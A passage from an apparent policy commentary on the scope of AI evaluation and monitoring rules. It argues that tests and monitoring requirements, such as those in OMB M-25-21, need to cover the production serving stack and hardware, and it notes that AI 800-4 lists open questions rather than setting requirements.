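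Tests on a separate copy of the model cannot reveal a fault in the replicas that serve customers, even if the evaluator works inside the company and examines the weights in detail. A promise of outside evaluation therefore covers the serving stack only if the evaluation includes the production router, software and chips, and continues after the model's release.

Rules on monitoring raise a similar question of scope. Rao and colleagues cite a White House memorandum, OMB M-25-21, that sets continuous-monitoring requirements for US federal agencies. An agency that buys a model through an API does not control the chips or the engine, so it would need a contract that gives it the provider's records. Rao and colleagues also cite an analysis that found that international standards and the EU's AI Act differ on what counts as an AI system. A rule that requires monitoring of "the AI system" would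 therefore be clearer if it named the serving stack and hardware. AI 800-4 lists problems and open questions but does not set requirements for providers.
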